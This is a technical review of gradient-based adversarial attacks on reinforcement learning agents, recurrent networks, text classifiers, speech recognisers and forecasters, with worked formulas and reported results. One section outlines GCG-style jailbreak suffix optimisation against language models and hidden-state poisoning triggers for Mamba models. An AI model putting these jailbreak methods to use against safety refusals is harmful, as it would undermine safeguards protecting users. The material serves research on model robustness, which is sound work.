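# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and recurrent networks: the fast gradient sign method and what followed

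## Background: gradient attacks, agents and recurrent networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In a typical case, a photograph's pixels change by less than the eye can notice, and an image classifier then assigns it to the wrong category, often with high confidence. Researchers had demonstrated a version of the problem on spam filters by 2004. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two groups independently found in 2013 that they could produce such inputs effectively by following the model's gradients, which measure how its error changes as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which appeared a year later, reduced the search to one gradient and one step.

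Most of the early work dealt with classifiers that label single images. Reinforcement learning agents and recurrent networks process a series of inputs over time. An agent acts on what it observes, and its action changes what it will observe next. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries numbers forward from earlier items to later ones. An attacker can therefore alter many inputs instead of one, and a change early in the sequence may do damage much later.

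### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear score. The model multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, which gives w·x. Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most ε, the budget. Adding a change η to the input moves the score by w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …, and the attacker can choose each term separately. The most that wᵢηᵢ can contribute is ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. So the best change is

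η = ε·sign(w),

and it moves the score by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. Take w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. The best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the score moves by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08.

That shift is small, as it always will be with only three inputs. But with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. A standard agent for Atari video games takes in 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score shifts by about 0.28. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.001 × √28,224, or about 0.0017,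 which is 168 times smaller than when the attacker chooses the signs.

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input its loss J (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is roughly so: J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ. The gradient ∇ₓJ now plays the part of w, and the same argument gives the general formula:

x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct answer. Backpropagation, the algorithm that training uses to find how the loss depends on the weights, also delivers its dependence on the inputs.

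For logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change for a given ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent after FGSM with ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits.

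It is less clear why such a crude approximation works. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are "too linear to resist" because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly and found the opposite of what it predicts. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This weakens the explanation, but FGSM can still work because it only needs the loss to rise overall across one step. The result also suggests that an attacker should do better by recomputing the gradient along the way.

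### Other norms and repeated steps

One way to limit an attacker is to let each input value change by at most ε, which is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) also uses two other limits, with their sizes matched to the first. In the table, g is the gradient and d is the number of inputs. The last column applies each rule to the three-weight example above.

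| Norm | Limit on the change | Best change for a linear score | Shift in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | no entry above ε | ε·sign(g) | 0.08 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length at most ε√d | ε√d·g/‖g‖₂ | about 0.095 |
| ℓ1 | sizes of all entries sum to at most εd | spend everything on the entries with the largest \|g\| | 0.15 |

This order follows from how the budgets are matched. On a linear score, the ℓ1 attack does at least as well as the ℓ2 attack, and the ℓ2 attack at least as well as the ℓ∞ attack, unless the permitted range of pixel values limits the changes. For the Atari input with ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. A person might well notice that, whereas the ℓ∞ version is invisible. Attacks compared "at the same ε" can therefore differ in both strength and visibility.

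Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. It repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵏ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can run it from several such points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defence as a single problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach, min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)]. FGSM and PGD are then a rough and a careful attempt at the inner maximum, and adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, is an attempt at the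 whole.

The difference between FGSM and PGD is clearest on networks that have some defence. FGSM alone cut an undefended digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2 per cent to 6.4 per cent, so PGD could add little. A network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, scored 87.3 per cent on clean images, 56.1 per cent under FGSM and 45.8 per cent under PGD with 20 steps. Networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to cope with the narrow family of changes that FGSM produces, but showed no robustness against PGD. Testing them with FGSM alone would have made the defence look successful.

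### Agents and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward instead of by labelled examples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the usual notation in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may show all or only part of the state, and picks an action aₜ. The action earns a reward rₜ and takes the environment to its next state. In Pong, the state is the positions and motion of the ball and paddles, the observation is the screen, and the agent receives a reward for winning a point.

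The agent aims for a high return, the total reward over an episode. Training normally uses a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37. Experiments often report the undiscounted sum.

The policy, written π(a|s), maps the agent's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. The value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onwards, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a in that state. Many training methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate one of these quantities alongside the policy network, called the actor. An attacker with access to the critic can use it to estimate which states are bad for the agent.

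*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which computes a Q-value for every available action in one pass, so the agent can take the action with the highest value. Its input is a stack of the game's last four frames. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, and the stack supplies a short-term memory without a recurrent network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains the policy directly, using an objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio.

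FGSM requires a correct answer y, which an agent does not have. Attackers commonly use the action the policy already prefers as y, and raise the loss on that action to make it less likely. This attack is myopic because it targets the current decision without regard to later steps. Changing that decision may have little or no effect on the agent's total reward if the second-best action was nearly as good.

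So an attack that raises the loss more does not necessarily lower the return more. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested FGSM and PGD on agents that land a simulated spacecraft. They averaged the return over several attack budgets, on a scale where 1 is the unattacked level. A DQN agent scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under the supposedly stronger PGD. An agent trained by soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions such as engine thrust, scored 0.967 under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD. With one trained agent per method, the small DQN gap may be due to chance, but the soft actor-critic gap is very unlikely to be. The PPO agent improved under attack, scoring between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues rightly do not call this robustness, since the agent played badly before the attack and the disturbance acted as helpful noise.

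### Recurrent networks and unrolling

An ordinary feed-forward network computes its output from the present input alone. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state h, which it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new input. In the simple form that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use as their example,

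hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ + b),

where w, u and b are learned weights and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps the result between −1 and 1. The output at each step depends on hₜ, and through it on everything the network has read so far.

The loop is an obstacle for gradient attacks because backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which cannot be applied around a cycle. Unrolling the network removes the loop by making one copy for each time step and feeding each copy's hidden state to the next. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) describes the result as a feed-forward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. Training adds up the weight gradients from all the copies, since they share their weights. An attacker instead computes a separate gradient for each input xₜ and moves that input by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Papernot and colleagues note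 that FGSM therefore carries over unchanged as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Sensor readings are continuous but words are not, so the first attack on a recurrent network, a classifier of movie reviews, was less simple than the formula.

How far back such an attack can reach depends on how strongly early inputs affect later states. In the simple network above, the effect of x₁ on h₁₀ contains the factor w nine times, along with slopes of the tanh curve that are never above 1. With w = 0.5, the nine factors multiply to about 0.002, and the first input has almost no influence on the tenth state. With w = 1.5, they multiply to about 38, and the gradient can blow up. Both problems make long sequences hard to learn. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses them by adding a memory cell c, updated as cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ, where c̃ₜ is the candidate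 new content. The "gates" fₜ and iₜ are learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content stays and how much of the new is added. While fₜ is close to 1, the cell's content passes from step to step almost intact, and so does the gradient. An LSTM that remembers well should therefore also let an early disturbance affect later steps more.

The gradient for x₁ depends on all the inputs that come after it. An attacker altering a finished recording has those inputs, but one tampering with a live stream must either guess them or use a myopic attack that ignores them.

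### What the attacker may change

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized the threat model shared by most attacks on trained agents. When the environment is in state s, the attacker replaces the agent's observation with ν(s), which must come from a set B(s) of allowed observations, typically all those within ε of s. The agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The paper gives the example of a car that hits a wall because a faulty position signal makes it plan its route from the wrong place.

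The attacker's budget applies separately at each time step. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) writes the same model with a separate change δₜ for each step and limits every coordinate of δₜ to within ε. Each observation stays close to the truth, but the effects of the agent's wrong actions add up, and the car can end up far off course. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as the main difference from supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues assume for their analysis that ν depends only on the current state. This assumption is too narrow for an agent with a hidden state, because the most harmful observation then also depends on the agent's memory.

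An observation attack changes what a trained agent sees but leaves its network unchanged, which distinguishes it from three related problems. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or rewards, so the agent learns the wrong policy. In a two-player game, an opponent sees the true state and changes it by acting, for instance by blocking the agent's way. A change in dynamics alters physical properties, such as the mass of a robot's arm, but the agent still sees correctly.

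Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have the victim's weights and can compute its gradients, while black-box attackers have neither. NIST defines the terms more strictly, reserving "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, and calling the range of cases in between "gray-box". Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker would count as gray-box under this definition, since it can train its own policy in the victim's environment. It computes FGSM perturbations on this substitute policy and applies them to the victim, relying on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to work on another with the same task.

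*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) questions how realistic observation attacks are, since they need real-time access to the agent, and studies fixed changes to the agent's surroundings instead. An attacker who can rewrite a robot's camera feed 30 times a second could perhaps do more harm by easier means. The threat model is better justified by sensor errors, which occur without an attacker. An agent that withstands the worst error within ε will also withstand ordinary errors within that bound.

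## Movie reviews: the first attack on a recurrent network

Papernot and colleagues mainly attacked an LSTM that labels movie reviews as positive or negative, a stand-in for software that analyses intelligence reports. FGSM cannot alter words directly because it makes small numerical changes. Such a change can make a pixel slightly brighter, but adding 0.01 to "good" does not produce another word. The attacker therefore has to measure how strongly the output depends on each word, and then find real words that push the output toward the wrong label.

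### How much each step matters

The attack measures each input's influence with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry J[i, j] = ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is the change in output step j per unit of change in input step i. To compute it, Papernot and colleagues unroll the network and apply the chain rule from output j back to input i. FGSM's gradient has one number per input, the effect on the loss, whereas the Jacobian has a separate number for each output.

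A network with a single hidden number, hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ), shows how recurrence decides which inputs matter most. Suppose that only the final state h₃ counts and that all values stay near zero, where tanh has a slope of about 1. Each step back in time brings in another factor of w, so the derivatives of h₃ for x₃, x₂ and x₁ are u, w·u and w²·u. With u = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shift under FGSM is 0.1 times the sum of their absolute values:

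| w | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ | Derivative for x₃ | Shift in h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.175 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.364 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.175 |

An attacker who can change only one input should pick x₃ when w is 0.5 and x₁ when w is 1.2. When w is −0.5, the attacker must lower x₂ while raising the other two, since raising all three would move h₃ by only 0.075. The shifts are linear estimates. The real tanh gives smaller shifts, 0.173 for w = 0.5 and 0.345 for w = 1.2, because the curve flattens as the state moves away from zero.

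Larger networks follow a similar pattern. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) derived an upper bound on how much an attack can change the hidden state. The bound grows exponentially with how strongly the state influences itself, but only in proportion to how strongly the input influences the state.

An input's influence also depends on how the network uses its states. The review classifier averages the LSTM's output over all the words before classifying the review. If the small network with w = 0.5 averaged h₁, h₂ and h₃, x₁ would affect all three terms and x₃ only one. The derivatives of the average with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ would be 0.58, 0.5 and 0.33, so the first input would matter most.

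Papernot and colleagues used the full Jacobian on a small network that turns one sequence into another. They generated 100 pairs of ten-step sequences, with five numbers per input step and three per output step, and made outputs correlate strongly with the input one or two steps earlier. To alter one output step with little effect on the others, the attacker picks inputs with a large derivative for that step and small derivatives for the rest. In the example they plotted, a sizeable change to one number at input step 4 altered one number at output step 5, and a sizeable change to one number at input step 6 altered one at output step 8. These delays of one and two steps match those in the data. The example shows that an attack can target a chosen output step, but they did not measure how often it works.

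### Replacing words

The review classifier has a dictionary of 10,000 common words and one extra entry for everything else. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers, and the LSTM reads those lists. Embeddings are continuous, so the Jacobian exists. But only about 10,000 points in the 128-dimensional space correspond to words, and a step of size ε will almost never land on one. Papernot and colleagues' algorithm deals with this as follows:

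1. Run the classifier on the review and record its label y.
2. Make a copy of the review to alter.
3. As long as the classifier still gives the copy the label y, pick a word i in it.
4. Take the signs of the 128 derivatives of the score for y with respect to that word's embedding. Search the dictionary for the word z that minimises ‖sign(xᵢ − z) − sign(J[i, y])‖, where xᵢ is the embedding of the current word.
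5. Put z in the place of word i, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 subtracts z from the old word, so a good match means that z lies in the direction that lowers the score for y. With only two labels, that raises the score of the other label. Papernot and colleagues do not specify how to pick word i, and their formula uses the Jacobian of the original review even after several words have changed.

The algorithm keeps FGSM's sign but has no ε. The new word may lie anywhere in the embedding space, and the only measure of the attack's size is the number of words it changes. Signs suit FGSM because it moves every coordinate by the same amount, so only the direction is left to choose. But two words can differ by a lot in some coordinates and by little in others, so matching signs can select the wrong word. Suppose the gradient of the loss for a word is (1, 0.1, 0.1). The algorithm would prefer a replacement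 that changes the embedding by (−1, 0.1, 0.1), which matches two of the three signs, to one that changes it by (1, −0.1, −0.1), which matches only one. Yet the first would lower the loss by an estimated 0.98, and the second would raise it by the same amount. With 128 coordinates such a reversal is less likely, but the rule still ignores which coordinates matter most.

### Nine words in seventy-one

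Papernot and colleagues trained the LSTM on about 2,000 reviews. It labelled all of them correctly, and 78.21 per cent of 500 test reviews. They then changed its label on every training review by replacing an average of 9.18 words, about one in eight, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In their printed example, replacing the opening "I" of a negative review with "Excellent" made the classifier label it positive: "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

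The 100 per cent success rate is less impressive than it sounds, since the algorithm keeps replacing words until the label changes. The average of 9.18 replaced words is more informative, but the network had trained on these reviews and, judging by the gap in accuracy, had partly memorised them. It is unclear whether that makes them easier or harder to attack. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random replacements.

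Later experiments on other LSTMs address both gaps. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) attacked 1,000 test reviews that an LSTM with 90 per cent test accuracy had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on 97 per cent of them, changing 14.7 per cent of the words on average. In *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), altering a random tenth of the words fooled an LSTM on only 0.8 per cent of reviews. So neither memorised reviews nor the amount of damage to the text is needed to explain why LSTMs fail, although both papers used different attacks from the one in 2016.

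A more serious problem is that the attack does not constrain meaning. If an attacker replaces nine words of a bad review with glowing ones, the review may have become more positive, in which case the classifier is right to change its label. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work and reported no test with human readers. Alzantot and colleagues called the altered texts incoherent.

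An obvious remedy is to take a small FGSM step in the embedding space and then choose the nearest real word. Li and colleagues tested this on their LSTM, and it succeeded on 31.5 per cent of reviews. Their own attack, which uses gradients to find influential words and then misspells them or swaps in a close neighbour, succeeded on 86.7 per cent. The first method probably did worse because the nearest word after a small step is often still the original. Choosing the nearest word can also make the text unreadable. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the output of this method as "word-salad". In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), FGSM made a classifier label a description of a motorcycle as a company, but the altered description was unreadable.

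### Estimating a swap before making it

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a better way to use the gradient. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the character present and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b removes the 1 at a and puts it at b, so the estimated change in the loss is

∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

One forward and one backward run of the network give this estimate for every possible swap in the text, whereas testing the swaps directly would take a separate run for each character at each position. To make several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a few promising altered texts and recomputes the gradient after each change. In a network that reads words, the same formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two words' embeddings. It uses sizes as well as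 signs and would pick the right word in the example above.

HotFlip attacked a model that sorted news stories into four subjects, using a convolutional layer that reads characters and a two-layer LSTM. Changing up to 10 per cent of the characters caused misclassifications in more than 90 per cent of stories, even when a success required at least 90 per cent confidence in the wrong subject. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classification from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49 to 85.71 per cent, since people mentally correct a few typing errors. Deka and colleagues point out that a spellchecker could catch these errors too.

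Because the estimate takes little computation, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also train the classifier on attacked stories. This cut the attack's success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 per cent and slightly reduced errors on clean text. They thought the classifier remained vulnerable mainly because the training attack made all its swaps at once from a single gradient, while the test attack used the beam search.

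Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional sentiment classifier and required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a similar embedding. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the sentences the classifier labelled correctly. The 2016 attack targeted a different model and made a different number of changes, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Still, the earlier attack probably succeeded in large part because it could change what a review said.

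### Keeping the meaning

Alzantot and colleagues avoided this limit without using gradients. They generated altered reviews by substituting synonyms, used a language model to discard words that did not fit the context, and combined the most damaging versions for up to 20 rounds. When 20 volunteers judged the sentiment of the altered reviews, 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original label.

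In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked a stricter question, whether the changes had preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant agreement that they had, Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler, a similar synonym attack, averaged 3.28. The two attacks introduced grammatical errors into 38 per cent of the texts they altered. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's requirements to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20 per cent.

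The two sets of answers are compatible, because a review can change its meaning and remain negative. A sentiment classifier's new label is an error if the sentiment hasn't changed, so Alzantot and colleagues' attack still succeeded, although they were wrong to describe the texts as semantically similar.

Using a stronger language model did not ensure that replacements preserved a review's meaning. Deka and colleagues used GPT-2 to propose replacements that fit the preceding words, and went through each review once, from start to finish. One of their examples moved an LSTM from 99.99 per cent confidence in "negative" to 97.88 per cent in "positive", but one of the changes replaced "bad" with "fantastic".

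### Discrete attacks on language models

By 2025 and 2026, the main targets of this method were large language models, and the usual aim was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker adds a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the request and adjusts them to make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here's how" more likely. Readability no longer matters much, since the attacker writes the whole prompt. The standard algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which is derived from HotFlip. According to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), GCG uses the gradient only to list promising replacements. It then runs the model on these candidates and keeps the one with the best actual loss.

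That check matters a great deal. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 such algorithms on four open models, with the same limit on computation for each. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and PAL, a variant that samples its candidates slightly differently, came first with about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked about 5, level with GCG. The gradient still helps, since the gap between PAL and RAL is larger than the 1.48 ranks that the significance test requires. But a search that tests enough candidates can do nearly as well without it. Ben-Tov and Sharif also cite work in which AI agents search for better algorithms.

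Larger models seem harder to attack in this way, though not on every task. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) applied GCG to Pythia language models of different sizes, and one of the tasks was again to classify movie reviews. On the review and spam tasks, extra computation generally helped the attacker less against larger models. On two artificial tasks, checking a password and comparing word lengths, size made almost no difference. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also found lower success rates on larger models. It also warns that counting an attack as successful because of how the answer begins gives much higher rates than judging the whole answer.

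Most of these victim models are Transformers, which can access every earlier token directly and so don't need to compress the past into a hidden state. However, recurrence has returned in models such as Mamba, whose state follows hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ. Aₜ has the same role as w in the small network above, but it depends on the current token, so an attacker can choose tokens that make it small. If six tokens in a row each preserve 30 per cent of the old state, less than 0.1 per cent of it remains.

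Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested this with true-or-false questions about research abstracts, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hand-written phrases, placed between the abstracts and the questions, cut a Mamba model's score from 0.242 to an average of 0.09. A Transformer of similar size stayed at 0.98 or above. But the Transformer had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the Mamba model, which did poorly even before the attack. The hidden state provides more direct evidence. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token triggers and compared the first layer's state after a text plus the trigger with its state after the trigger alone. For the best trigger, the two states pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.997), so that layer retained little of the preceding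 text.

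## Speech and sensor streams: perturbing continuous sequences

FGSM applies directly to sound waves and sensor readings because both are continuous, but attacking them is difficult because they extend over time. An attack on speech may have to control a whole sentence, and a change to one sensor reading affects every later prediction that uses it.

### Forcing a sentence on a speech recogniser

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built on LSTMs. A preprocessing step splits the recording, sampled 16,000 times per second, into 50 frames per second and computes the frequencies in each. For every frame, the network then assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a "blank" token. The attacker knows the network's weights and wants the transcript to match a chosen sentence exactly.

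The training data pair recordings with sentences but do not mark which frame belongs to which letter. DeepSpeech therefore uses a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which considers every possible way of labelling the frames. A labelling counts towards a sentence if merging repeated tokens and then deleting the blanks produces that sentence. Suppose the target is "no" and the network gives these probabilities for three frames:

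| Token | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Five labellings reduce to "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, blank-n-o, n-blank-o and n-o-blank. Multiplying the probabilities along each one gives 0.108, 0.108, 0.054, 0.144 and 0.054. These add up to 0.468, so the CTC loss is −ln 0.468, or about 0.76. An attacker can lower this loss by making any of the five more likely, without deciding in advance when each letter should occur.

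For a recording x and a target sentence t, Carlini and Wagner look for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c·CTC(x + δ, t),

while keeping the loudest point of δ below a limit τ. The constant c sets how much the target sentence matters compared with quietness. Whenever the attack succeeds, they lower τ and continue, for up to 5,000 iterations. An earlier attack on speech recognisers had built its sound one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner instead adjust all the samples together, using gradients that run back through the LSTM and the preprocessing. This suits a recurrent victim, because a change in an early frame also affects later letters.

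They tried ten wrong target sentences on each of 100 recordings, and every attempt succeeded. The average distortion was −31 decibels, so the peak of the change was about 2.8 per cent as high as the peak of the recording. The 95 per cent interval ran from −45 to −15 decibels, or from 0.6 to 18 per cent. Each extra letter in the target raised the distortion by about 0.1 decibels. Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because they contain more sounds that the attacker can keep or suppress. Suppressing sounds requires little distortion, since changes below −45 decibels could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

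The CTC loss is somewhat inefficient for the attacker because it keeps strengthening letters that already match the target. If the transcript is "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which held the labelling from the first stage constant and stopped optimizing a frame once the right token was the most likely one. This cut the average distortion to −38 decibels, or 1.3 per cent. However, the second stage guarantees success only against a decoder that takes the most likely token in each frame. A beam-search decoder, which compares several labellings, often produced a sentence close but not identical to the target.

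A single FGSM step did poorly at this task. In Carlini and Wagner's plotted example, moving in the FGSM direction at first lowered the CTC loss faster than moving towards the known successful attack, but the loss levelled off before falling below 10, where the transcript became correct. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many LSTM steps, which make the output a strongly nonlinear function of the waveform. The gradient signs computed at the original recording soon stop being accurate as the waveform changes, so an iterative attack recomputes them.

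Aiming for a specific sentence also makes a single step less likely to succeed. If one step got each of 20 letters right with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it would get the whole sentence right only 12 per cent of the time. A single step cannot make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence, but FGSM could still make it mistranscribe a phrase, which takes only one wrong letter. Iterative attacks did so with less distortion.

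Carlini and Wagner called their changes nearly inaudible. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing attacks of this kind. The decibel measure helps explain the disagreement, because it compares the loudest point of the change with the loudest point of the recording, so the change may be quite audible during a pause. Qin and colleagues used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones, to place the changes where people would not hear them. They confirmed this in a study with listeners, and their attack still made the system transcribe the chosen sentence every time.

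The 2018 attack also failed when a loudspeaker played the altered recording to a microphone, and even a little random noise could undo it. Making it withstand such noise raised the distortion by about 10 decibels. Making it withstand MP3 compression raised the distortion by about 15 decibels, which multiplies its amplitude by more than five. Qin and colleagues made progress on playback with changes that survived simulated room acoustics.

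Speech recognition has since moved largely from LSTMs to Transformers. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a Transformer that generates its transcript token by token and does not use CTC. The same kind of optimisation applies to any recogniser with a differentiable loss, but the success rates and distortions measured on DeepSpeech may not carry over.

### FGSM on time series

A forecaster reads a window of recent values, such as hourly electricity use, and predicts the next ones. To attack it with FGSM, researchers changed only the loss, replacing the classification loss with the mean squared error between the forecast and the true future values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes early examples. In 2020, Mode and Hoque applied FGSM and its iterated form, which is PGD without the random start, to convolutional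 networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Other researchers used PGD to attack convolutional and LSTM models that forecast wind power.

The same attacks work on time-series classifiers. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) compared one FGSM step with ten on three standard data sets. The table gives the percentage of test series whose predicted class changed.

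| Victim | Attack | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | FGSM | 36.1 | 53.3 | 82.4 |
| LSTM | iterated FGSM | 11.3 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| PatchTST (Transformer) | FGSM | 38.2 | 87.6 | 62.9 |
| PatchTST (Transformer) | iterated FGSM | 67.4 | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | FGSM | 38.2 | 6.4 | 22.7 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | iterated FGSM | 88.7 | 98.9 | 96.9 |

Iterating the attack helped in eight of the nine cases, most against the convolutional network. On GunPoint, testing with FGSM alone would have made that network look robust, as it did with some defended image classifiers. The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, where the single step changed about 65 of 180 predictions and the iterated attack about 20. Small steps may have stalled at a local peak of the loss that one large step jumped over. The budgets were large, at 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised readings,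 so these rates are weak evidence about attacks that nobody would notice.

Optimisation again works better than gradient signs for forcing a model to produce a chosen forecast. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted an earlier image attack by Carlini and Wagner to two forecasters that are not recurrent, PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. On one set of readings from electricity transformers, PatchTST's forecasts were an average distance of 0.358 from the target before the attack. FGSM reduced the distance to 0.264, PGD to 0.262 and the adapted attack to 0.210. Adding a term that also matched the forecast's frequencies to the target's reduced it to 0.198.

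But the target was the true future with each value raised by 10 per cent of its size. A forecast that moves closer to this target may also move closer to the truth, so the attack could have improved the forecasts. A real attacker also would not know the true future, which is needed to set this target.

FGSM changes the values in a sequence but not their timing. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) shows how this can limit an attack on models that recognise characters from the path of a pen, recorded as a series of coordinates. FGSM changes computed on a convolutional network cut that network's accuracy on digits from 98.9 to 73.8 per cent, but the same altered digits cut the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence in both directions, only from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent.

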